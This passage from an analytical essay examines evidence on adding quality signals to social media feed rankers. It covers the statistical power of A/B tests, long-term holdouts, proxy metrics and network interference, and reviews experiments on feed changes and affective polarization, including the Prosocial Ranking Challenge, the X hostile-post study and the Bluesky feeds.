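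The comparison at equal β is hard to interpret because β is a weight in one policy, a probability in another and a minimum in the third. A company choosing among them would want to know which loses the least satisfaction for the same fairness. Under the probabilistic policy, if the fairest playlist is 35% less satisfying on average, showing it 20% of the time lowers satisfaction by 7%. A blend should lose less at low weights because it starts with playlists that are almost as relevant as the best one, so the near-tie argument for blending predicts that satisfaction will stay nearly flat there. But 20% is only the nominal weight, and a drop in satisfaction can be real even if it is too small to be statistically significant.

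The 20% can't be treated as a general allowance for quality. An obscure singer can please a listener as much as a famous one, and many people use a music service partly to discover something new. Accurate news and sound health advice may compete with more enjoyable alternatives, and the Spotify estimates don't show how much weight users would tolerate in those areas. They also don't show how much the policies helped artists, because a varied playlist won't necessarily win a little-known band lasting listeners.

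### How many people a test needs

A randomized test avoids most of the problems with old logs. The company assigns users at random to the old rule or the new one and compares the two groups' averages. News events, holidays and other product changes affect both groups alike, so with enough users any remaining difference comes from the rule.

How many users are enough depends on the size of the effect. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for 80% power in a simple comparison of two groups:

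n = 2(z + 0.84)²ω / τ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, ω is the variance of the outcome from person to person, and τ is the effect. For the usual 5% significance level, z is 1.96. If τ is in standard deviations, ω is 1:

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |
| 0.03 | 17,422 |
| 0.01 | 156,800 |

Small doses are very hard to test because the formula squares the effect. If the effect is proportional to the dose, testing a fifth of the dose takes 25 times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Measuring attitudes also requires a survey, and if one person in 20 answers it, a platform has to invite about 125,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05. An internal Facebook document described the company's sentiment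 metrics as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

With 1,000 people per group, a test would detect an effect of 0.05 only about one time in five. The estimate would have to reach about 0.088 to be significant, so any test that detected the effect would overstate it by at least 75%. If a small experiment finds no significant effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that a quality signal does nothing, and any effect it does find is probably exaggerated.

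Sometimes the effect is large but confined to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change for all users may really be a 10% change for 10% of them. Similarly, an average effect of 0.05 could be an effect of 0.5 in a tenth of users and none in the rest. A test on that tenth alone would need only 63 people per group, if the researchers could identify the affected users in advance. Searching through dozens of subgroups afterward would turn up some large differences by chance.

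A company can also get more out of the same number of users. In the blending example, a quality weight of 0.05 left 98% of feeds unchanged. A standard test still averages the clicks on all those identical feeds, which add noise and no information about the difference between the rules. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, gives each outcome this weight instead:

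weight = (π(a|x) − π′(a|x)) / π₀(a|x)

The denominator, π₀, is the probability that a user in either group of the test would see the item. Where the two rules agree, the weight is zero. If users are split equally and only 2% of feeds differ, the estimate's variance falls to about a fiftieth, so the test needs roughly a fiftieth of the visits. Jeunen proves that the variance is never higher than in the ordinary comparison and confirms the gains in simulations.

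The method is attractive for small doses of the quality signal, but it can miss slow effects because it ignores visits when the feed matches what the old rule would have shown. Someone who found a useful article yesterday may behave differently on such a visit today. The method therefore measures the immediate response to changed posts and misses any habit they create.

Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, goes further and shows that an A/B test can choose the worse of two algorithms more often than offline evaluation does. In an A/B test, each algorithm gets its own group of users, so the chance errors in the two results are unrelated. Offline evaluation scores both algorithms on the same data, and if the data happen to flatter one, they often flatter the other too:

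variance of the difference = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If two estimates each have a standard error of 1 and are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard error of 1.41. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.45. Konishi's remedy is to construct an algorithm halfway between A and B and compare it with each of them, using shared data for each comparison. Live tests still have a clear advantage when the new rule shows items the old one never showed.

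### When the verdict changes with time

A large test can measure a two-week effect precisely and still be a poor guide to the two-year effect. At Facebook, a random group of users called the "minimal integrity holdout" had fewer quality terms in their ranking. Their activity was up after a month, including about 0.4% more impressions, but down after two years. The terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content mattered most.

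YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, so a company deciding then would have seen only a loss. By three months watch time had recovered, and it then rose above that of a holdout group.

A simple model shows how an effect can change from positive to negative over time. Suppose clickbait makes people view 0.5% more posts per visit but disappoints them, so they visit 0.1% less often each month. After one month, total views are up by 0.4%. The two effects cancel out after about five months, and after two years total views are down by 1.9%. Both measurements are correct, but a company that extrapolated from the first would wrongly conclude that clickbait helps it.

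These are the best-known results in favor of quality signals, but the evidence for them is weaker than their fame suggests. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's one-month figure from a leaked document and the two-year result from a book by the reporter Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the later decline was. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Facebook also presumably kept changing its ranking over those two years. If it added quality terms that the holdout group didn't get, the two-year result measures the effect of more quality terms than the one-month result does.

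Other cases also suggest that the full effect of a change takes time to appear. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended, so a short test showed the direction of the effect but understated the loss.

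Even if the company waits, a quality signal may still not always make up for the engagement it loses at first. Viewers tend to regret clickbait and trashy videos, so removing them can plausibly bring people back, but viewers may be content with an entertaining falsehood.

Long holdouts also require the company to keep an old version of its system running and deny some users what it believes is a better product. Starting in 2016, Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed, and a 2022 paper reported that these users had about 38% fewer impressions a day. A holdout that covers many changes at once measures their combined effect, so it can't by itself show which one helped.

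### Using a faster metric as a stand-in

Since companies can't wait two years over every change, they look for a quick measure that predicts the slow one. Chou describes how Netflix combines a sensitive proxy metric with a "north star", the measure that the company actually cares about:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The best value of a depends on the size of the test and on how closely the two effects moved together in earlier tests. In a small test, the measured effect on the north star is mostly noise, so the proxy should count for more. The north star should get more weight as the test grows.

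Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with a total of 50 variants. The proxy metric was clicks, and the north star metric was plays, which are more closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the variants significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule put all the weight on clicks. The weight on clicks fell to 52% at the median size of 5 million, and to about 10% at 25 million.

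Chou's simulations also show why a bigger test doesn't fix a bad proxy. When a change affected the proxy but not the north star, a company that relied on the proxy alone became more likely to launch the change as the test grew, because more users made the company surer of the effect on the proxy.

This method is hard to apply to quality signals. Netflix estimates its weights from earlier tests in which clicks and plays generally rose together, and demoting clickbait is meant to break that pattern. Suppose it lowers clicks by 1% and raises plays by 0.5%. If a, the weight on clicks, is 0.52, the blended effect is −0.52 + 0.24, or −0.28, and Netflix would reject the change even though it raised plays, its north star. Before trusting a proxy for quality changes, a platform would need past experiments that varied quality itself. Clicks and plays both measure use of the product, so a platform with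 a different goal would need a different north star, such as a survey.

### Creators and friends

An ordinary test relies on the assumption that the group a user is assigned to doesn't affect anyone else's behavior. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they occur on a social network because people see what their friends share and creators make posts for both groups at once.

Suppose users see 100 rumors a month. Half are new, and the other half come from friends who saw them and passed them on. A quality signal removes 20% of the rumors from the feeds of users who have it. In a test on 1% of users, the treated group sees 80 rumors and everyone else still sees almost 100, so the measured effect is a 20% reduction.

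After a full launch, everyone sees fewer rumors and so passes on fewer. If S is the number that would reach a user's feed before the signal removes any, then:

S = 50 + 0.5 × 0.8S

This gives S ≈ 83, of which the user sees about 67. The true reduction is 33%, so the test understated it by two-fifths. Enlarging the test doesn't help. With half of all users treated, those with the signal see about 73 rumors and those without it about 91, so the difference is still 20%. The control group's feed has improved too, and the comparison uses that improved feed as its baseline.

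Creators' responses are even harder to measure this way. If 1% of users have a signal that halves their views of clickbait, a clickbait producer loses half a percent of its views and has little reason to change. After a full launch it would lose half its views, and the test can't show how it would respond to that. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long chronological-feed experiments measured effects only on viewers, not on producers or other users. They add that many publishers say they are sensitive to ranking changes in ways that tests on individual users don't capture.

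Alternatively, a platform can randomize creators instead of viewers. *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces* (2020), published by Meta, addresses the equivalent problem in online markets. It argues that recommender systems usually optimize buyers' actions, although long-term growth also depends on the value to sellers. But creators compete for the same places, so a test can overstate the effect of a change. If a platform boosts only one of two equally good creators, that one rises, the other falls, and the test shows a large gain, even though boosting both would leave them where they started.

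An experiment can also randomize whole regions or groups of friends, so that most of the interference stays inside a group. This requires many more people, because members of the same group resemble one another. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01 between the outcomes of members of the same group, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would then take about 69,000 people on each side instead of 6,272. Some influences, such as a change in what creators across a whole country produce, would still cross group boundaries.

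### Bots that copy real viewers

Outside researchers can't usually assign a platform's users to different ranking rules, but they can create accounts and control what those accounts watch. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used such accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from viewers' tastes.

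The study used browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans to select 125 viewing histories, 32 from mostly centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

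On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's viewing history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence.

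The design is clever, but its control group isn't quite right, because the panel members chose their videos while using YouTube with its recommendations. If earlier recommendations had led someone to a far-right channel that they later sought out on their own, the comparison would count those later visits as pure preference. The bot that copies a person's viewing shows what they watched with the recommender, and nobody knows what they would have watched without it.

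YouTube's recommender also already included quality measures. The company had changed its algorithm in 2019, and it said the changes cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The moderating influence might therefore come from those measures rather than from engagement ranking. The panel covered only desktop viewing. The bots compressed several months of activity into two or three days, and they could not get bored, change their minds or leave.

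In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to centrist videos, and the researchers tracked how long YouTube kept recommending far-right ones. Far-right videos had practically disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and the change was slower for bots with a longer history. During a short test of a new ranking signal, some parts of the system may therefore still be responding to what users watched before the test began.

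Simulated users that run on language models, such as the ones Li and colleagues gave extra news posts, can at least choose what to like and share. The researchers also control the simulated feed, so they can switch the quality signal on and off. An outsider who uses bots on a real platform can change the viewer but not the ranker. An outsider who wants to test a quality signal on real people needs either the company's cooperation or software that rearranges the feed on the user's screen.

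## Whether small amounts change what people see, do and think

Several research teams have changed real users' feeds without the platform's help, using browser extensions or feeds they built themselves. Their results are easier to compare when grouped by four types of outcome. Exposure is what appears in the feed. Use covers time spent, visits, likes and shares. Reported experience is what people say about their time on the platform, such as whether they enjoyed it. Attitudes and knowledge are what people think and know about the world outside it, including how they feel about political opponents.

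What people see, do and think can change separately. A curated post can appear in a feed without affecting anyone's opinions, and a feed that people enjoy less may still make them less hostile. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, finds clearer evidence that redesigns change what people see than that they reduce polarization. The experiments also change the feed by very different amounts, with some altering a tenth of it and others discarding the platform's order altogether.

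### Five arms and their doses

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which included the "Add News" arm, tested both kinds of change. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between opposing political groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. They ran all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts from the platform, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed what the server returned. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five arms or to a control group, which kept the platform's own ranking.

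| Arm | What the system did | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news posts on topics like those already in the feed | At most 15% of the user's daily posts |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | About 20% of the feed |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | All political posts, and at least 15% of the feed |
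| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by constructive qualities | The platform's whole batch |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, with penalties for hostile qualities | The platform's whole batch |

For Add News, the researchers used 95 outlets that two rating organizations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both list as highly reliable. They collected the outlets' recent posts every few hours and sampled them with a weight of one quarter for left-leaning outlets, one half for moderate ones and one quarter for right-leaning ones. For each user, the system drew 50 posts at random from those the platform had recently served, and for each of these it found the five news posts with the most similar content. It scored each news post by the number of times it came up in these matches and put the 50 highest-scoring posts into a queue in random order. The system didn't add the same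 post twice within 48 hours.

This matching probably makes the added news less jarring, but it makes the selection depend on the engagement ranker, because the system matched news to what the platform had shown the user rather than to what the user had chosen. The system also did nothing to keep the selection balanced between left and right, so someone whose feed is full of one side's favorite subjects could get a more lopsided selection than the 95 outlets produce as a group.

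Challenging Stereotypes used the language model GPT-4o to find posts such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician, and to filter out outrage bait and conspiracy theories. The chosen posts replaced the most political fifth of the feed. Diverse Approval used a smaller model to predict, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable and interesting an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least a 3 from both. The researchers didn't systematically check these predictions against people's opinions, so the arm tested the effect of predicted cross-party approval. Most feeds were already at least 15% political, so the actual dose was often above the minimum.

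The last two arms used classifiers from Google's Perspective system. Uprank Bridging sorted posts by B, the average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other version subtracted penalties:

score = B − ½P − ½T

P averages scores for divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T averages scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose a moving personal story blames an ethnic group for a crime and has B = 0.6, P = 0.8 and T = 0.4, while a dull notice about road repairs has B = 0.3, P = 0.1 and T = 0. Uprank Bridging puts the story first. With the penalties, the story scores 0 and the notice scores 0.25, so the notice comes first.

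These two arms added and removed nothing, but they moved the average item by about 30% of the length of the batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50. Shuffling a long list at random moves each item by about a third of the list's length on average, so little of the platform's order can have survived. Someone who stopped after ten posts would have seen a very different feed, even though the full batch contained the same posts as before. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes are small mixtures, as is Diverse Approval for users who see little politics. The Perspective arms replace the platform's order almost entirely.

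### What the five arms changed

The main attitude Stray and colleagues measured was affective polarization, or how much better people feel about their own party than about the other. Their index combines a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The table gives polarization and reported experience in standard deviations, and time in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

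| Arm | Polarization | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
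| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |

A pooled effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. If one picked a treated person and an untreated person at random, the treated person would be less polarized about 50.8% of the time. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change equals two and a half years of growth, but it is still less than 4% of the gap.

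About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler toward their own party and half from feeling warmer toward the other, but neither half is statistically significant on its own. Whether feeling cooler toward one's own party is an improvement is debatable.

The evidence for the pooled polarization effect is also fairly weak. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, enough that one could easily pass the 5% mark by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in reported experience meets that threshold, but the polarization result, at roughly 0.02, does not. Polarization moved in the same direction in all five arms, which supports the result, but the arms share one control group, so an unusual control group would have pushed every estimate the same way.

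Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest decline in the experience index, which covers whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. Stray and colleagues suggest that experience declined because news can be upsetting and because the posts came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The second explanation is doubtful, since Diverse Approval also inserted posts from such accounts and its effect on experience was close to zero.

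The researchers designed Add News to increase knowledge, but it didn't. In each survey, participants judged whether five recent headlines were true or false. The Add News group scored 0.089 standard deviations lower than expected from the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.13, so a gain of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. The test was crude. The system matched news to each user's topics, but the questions came from the top political stories, so someone could have read ten good articles about the oceans and still misjudged all five headlines. Still, the result does not support the idea that inserting reliable news makes people better informed.

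The arms had no significant pooled effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or estimates of the other side's support for it. But participants became slightly more trusting of people in general.

The changes in use are harder to interpret. Across the three platforms, people spent about 11 seconds a day less, which is only marginally significant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which fits this total but not the result for Facebook. Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day there on the computers the extension covered, so losing 0.37 minutes is a drop of nearly 7%. By comparison, YouTube temporarily lost 0.5% of its watch time after it demoted tabloid-style videos. Participants' use of X rose by about 11%, and the team says it doesn't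 know why.

The increase on X suggests that its ranker, like those at Meta and DoorDash, wasn't already maximizing engagement, at least for these users. The effect depends on which signal is added, though, since Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

### Who stayed, and on which screen

Stray and colleagues had to screen more than 250,000 people to find participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the sample. Only 5,700 answered the survey in the week before the election, and 3,739 answered the last one in January.

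Such losses would bias the comparison if the new rankings had driven people away. The new rankings can't have caused the first large loss, because the sample excludes only people who left in the first week, and everyone saw the platform's own ranking for at least 14 days after signing up. Later survey response rates were nearly the same in every arm, and the polarization result barely changed when the minimum stay was set at two days or two weeks instead of one week. Attrition therefore probably didn't create the effect, but the effect was measured only among people willing to keep research software on their computer for months for about $10.

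Excluding everyone who used X during the first two weeks reduces the estimated effect on polarization to 0.015 standard deviations, which is no longer significant. It also cuts the sample by about half, so the result doesn't prove that the treatments failed on Facebook and Reddit, but the evidence that they worked there is weak.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people mainly use social media on their phones. Participants had to report doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If someone did half of it there, news that made up 15% of what they saw on the computer made up 7.5% of everything they saw on social media. Participants spent eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites through the extension, so they spent little more than a minute a day on the added news if it got a proportional share of their attention.

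### Hiding a tenth of the feed for a week

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge adapted its method from an experiment run on X in the summer of 2024. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) reports the experiment, which changed how many hostile political posts people saw. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

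Such posts made up 10.6% of the average feed, or about 17 of the 158 posts participants saw on an average day. After three days without any change, the extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of one group for a week. This cut exposure by 91%, to one or two a day. In a separate experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%, to about 21 a day. In total, 1,256 people completed one of the two experiments.

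People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while scrolling, but their emotions in the survey afterward were no different from the control group's.

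Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but their experiment was too small to detect commercially important changes. For example, the repost rate was 0.46% with hostile posts pushed down and 0.74% in the control group. A real drop of that size, more than a third, would be a serious concern for a platform, but the difference was not statistically significant.

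Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-degree effect similar to the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap in warmth between the two parties. If half of that change came from each side, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.75 degrees. Levy's experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook found a reduction of just under 1 degree. All three effects are small and in the same direction.

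### Replacing the whole order

Changing a tenth of the feed can shift attitudes slightly, but the best-known experiments found that replacing the whole order had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. Other experiments in the series removed reshared posts, demoted sources that shared the user's politics or removed political ads. They found no detectable effect on these attitudes either.

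The experiments did change what people saw, most clearly by giving untrustworthy sources more views in the chronological feeds. But none of them selected posts for quality. The chronological feeds even dropped the quality terms in the platform's own ranking, and demoting like-minded sources makes room for the other side's posts whether they are thoughtful or insulting. The results therefore show that very large changes to a feed can leave attitudes unchanged, but they have little bearing on whether a quality signal would change them.

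In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another possible reason for the null results. In 2023 they assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and moved toward more conservative positions, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Perhaps people had followed accounts that the algorithm showed them and kept seeing those accounts' posts after it was switched off. The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years, so they could have missed effects that had already occurred. However, neither switch on X changed affective polarization.

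Bluesky lets outsiders build complete feeds, so researchers can replace the ranker instead of rearranging its output. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers led by William Brady assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking very frequent posters and toxic posts lower and favoring constructive dialogue.

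The largest changes were in what people saw. After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological feed, and Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement feed also had 57% more political posts. The diversified feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the diversified feed's algorithm made no top-down decisions about content, which is hard to reconcile with Northwestern's description of it. If the algorithm lowered the chance of toxic posts, some of the drop in toxicity was by design.

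The engagement feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. They underestimated how tolerant other users were of toxic posts, perhaps because they often saw people objecting to such posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. According to a summary of the published paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, there was no detectable change in how extreme people's views on issues were. The diversified feed made people's beliefs about norms more accurate but didn't significantly change how hostile they thought others were.

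After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Add News made people's experience worse. This may be because people mind losing hostile posts less than getting news they didn't ask for. The penalty-based arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is consistent with this. It ranked hostile posts lower without adding anything, and it reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience.

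*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) also replaced engagement ranking almost entirely, and it let users decide what counts as quality. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system sorted posts by the weighted sum of their scores. Predicted engagement had no weight in the sorting, but X's ranker had already chosen the couple of hundred posts to be sorted. The new order had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with the old one, which means that two posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% in a random shuffle.

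Replacing almost the entire order of a feed can produce a change that many users struggle to recognize, even when they are looking for it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people the top 20 posts of both feeds side by side and asked which one reflected their settings. People who had adjusted one value were right 73% of the time, and people who had adjusted several were right 62%, when guessing would have given 50%. The study didn't measure attitudes or time spent.

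A laboratory-style experiment found clearer effects on beliefs. Jason Burton and colleagues first had 500 Americans vote on 72 short argumentative posts, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. They then asked another 1,000 for their beliefs on six topics, showed them feeds of three posts and asked again. Posts approved by a person's own political side led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other selection, yet people rated them as more insightful. Posts approved by both sides increased agreement in some cases. In its abstract, the paper *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* reports only "partial support" for the hypotheses about the alternative rankings. People answered moments after reading the posts, so the effects may not last or occur in a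 real feed.

| Experiment | Size of the change | What changed | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues, Add News | Small: at most 15% of posts | Less polarization, worse experience, less time on Facebook | News knowledge, total time |
| Stray and colleagues, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Near-total reordering of each batch | Less polarization, less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Experience, total time |
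| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Small: about a tenth of posts | Warmer feelings toward the other party, less anger while scrolling | Use, emotions afterward |
| Meta, chronological feed | Near-total | More content from untrustworthy sources | Polarization and other political attitudes |
| Bluesky, diversified feed against engagement feed | Near-total | Less outrage, more accurate beliefs about norms, more enjoyment | Own behavior, perceived hostility |
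| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Near-total reordering | Order of posts, which users partly recognized | Use and attitudes not measured |

### "Small dose, small effect, therefore pointless"

Results like these invite an obvious objection, which needs four premises:

1. The quality signal changes only a small part of what people see.
2. A small change in what people see has only a small effect on them.
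3. The effect won't grow if the change lasts longer or reaches everyone.
4. An effect that small isn't worth having.

The first premise is true of Add News, but the share of a feed that an intervention changes can be a misleading measure of its strength. Piccardi and colleagues altered only about a tenth of the feed, yet they hid nearly all of the hostile political posts in it. Similarly, if one video in twenty were about public health, those videos might be most of the health information that someone sees.

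The effects in these experiments were small, but the evidence doesn't show that small doses were the reason. Add News left at least 85% of the feed unchanged and the penalty-based reordering rearranged nearly all of it, yet they had practically the same effect on polarization. Meta's chronological feeds were a much larger change and had no detectable effect on attitudes. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, adding about four hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as removing fifteen. Which posts change seems to matter at least as much as how many. However, the margins of error are too wide to establish that the effects were equal, and the treatments also differed in kind. None of these experiments gave different groups different amounts of the same treatment, which would be necessary to find out how the effect depends on dose.

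Most of the replies to the objection concern the third premise. The best supported reply, though it is only partly supported, is about duration. Conversations, ads and other one-time attempts to reduce polarization have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, well above anything a feed has achieved, but there are serious doubts about how long it lasts. By contrast, a platform can leave a ranking change in place indefinitely. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement goes further and calls the effects of such a change "permanent, and potentially compounding."

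The experiment found an effect over several months of ordinary use but didn't test whether it compounded. Stray and colleagues estimate a single effect for the November and January surveys together, so their result can't show whether it grew or shrank in between. They suspect it had leveled off, because users usually adjust to ranking changes within about three months. But Add News didn't start on Facebook until October 21, so some people there had seen it for less than three months when they answered the last survey. If the effect had leveled off, it wouldn't compound for the same users. Nobody surveyed participants after the extension was gone.

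The network effects of changing a feed are mostly conjecture. If less polarized people share less polarizing posts, changing everyone's feed would also improve what their friends see, and a test on scattered volunteers would miss this. Stray and colleagues cite earlier experiments to support the idea that less polarized people share less polarizing posts. But newer studies haven't found significant changes in behavior. People in the Bluesky experiment didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposting, though both studies could have missed small changes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 1.2 million posts and comments that its participants wrote, and analyzing them would be a good test of whether a different feed leads people to write differently.

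Even if nobody's behavior changed, a full launch should further reduce exposure to hostile posts, as in the earlier example of rumors that friends pass on. How much this would increase the effect on attitudes is unknown.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changes the mobile feed too, which is reasonable for people who do most of their scrolling there. But this extrapolation assumes that more treatment produces a larger effect, which the experiments haven't established. The team also expects creators to make more constructive posts if those posts reach more people, but a test on a few thousand viewers can't show whether creators would do so.

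The fourth premise concerns how much a small effect matters, and the usual reply is that on a large platform even a small effect changes many people. Suppose polarization follows a bell curve on a platform with 100 million users, and the most polarized 10% refuse to have anything to do with the other side. If everyone's polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, about 470,000 people would drop below that threshold. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has tested the assumption that the shift is the same for everyone, including people near the extreme. It's also unclear whether the shift has consequences, since the same treatments had no significant effect on support for political violence.

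On a large platform, small drawbacks also affect many people. If 10% of the users are unhappy with their experience, a decline of 0.038 standard deviations makes about 680,000 more people unhappy. If the platform's size is a reason to care about an effect of 0.027, it is also a reason to care about this decline. The penalty-based reordering looks better than Add News because it had almost the same estimated effect on polarization and no significant decline in experience, although the experiment was too small to show that one arm was better than the other.

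## Whether the ranker learns to cancel the signal

A browser extension applies a quality signal from outside the platform's ranker, but when a platform builds the signal into its own system, the ranker may adapt and cancel it. This worry rests on two arguments. First, engineers regularly retrain the ranker on logs of what users did, so if curated items earn less engagement, the new model will give lower scores to them and to similar items. Second, every quality measure is imperfect, and a system that maximizes engagement subject to such a measure will favor the items that satisfy it with the least loss of engagement, including some that only appear to be high quality. If both arguments hold, the feed drifts back toward what it would have been without the signal, even though the official dose stays the same.

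A ranker can offset a quality signal as a side effect of predicting clicks more accurately, but it learns to cancel the signal, in the strict sense, only if training rewards it for reducing the signal's effect.

### A fixed blend on top of a predictor

In the simplest design, one model predicts engagement, another supplies a quality score, and engineers set the weight by hand. Training adjusts the engagement model to reduce its error, for example the squared difference between the prediction e and the observed outcome y:

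loss = (e − y)²

Neither the quality score nor its weight appears in this formula. In the six-post example, a model that inflated B's predicted engagement to keep it above D would make a worse prediction and increase its loss. So this design never rewards the predictor for evading the blend. (Blending inside the training loss is different, because there the two gradients can conflict.)

The measurement argument still applies, and it doesn't require any learning, so the problem can appear on the first day, before any retraining. Suppose a classifier gives two health videos the same quality score, 0.90. One is a careful explainer whose score is accurate, with predicted engagement of 0.50. The other is an imitation with a true quality of 0.30 and predicted engagement of 0.70. Because the quality scores are tied, the blend ranks the imitation first at any quality weight below 1. If the imitation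 replaces a post whose quality was also scored at 0.30, accurately, the platform records a quality gain of 0.60 but users see no improvement.

### What the theory of imperfect proxies implies

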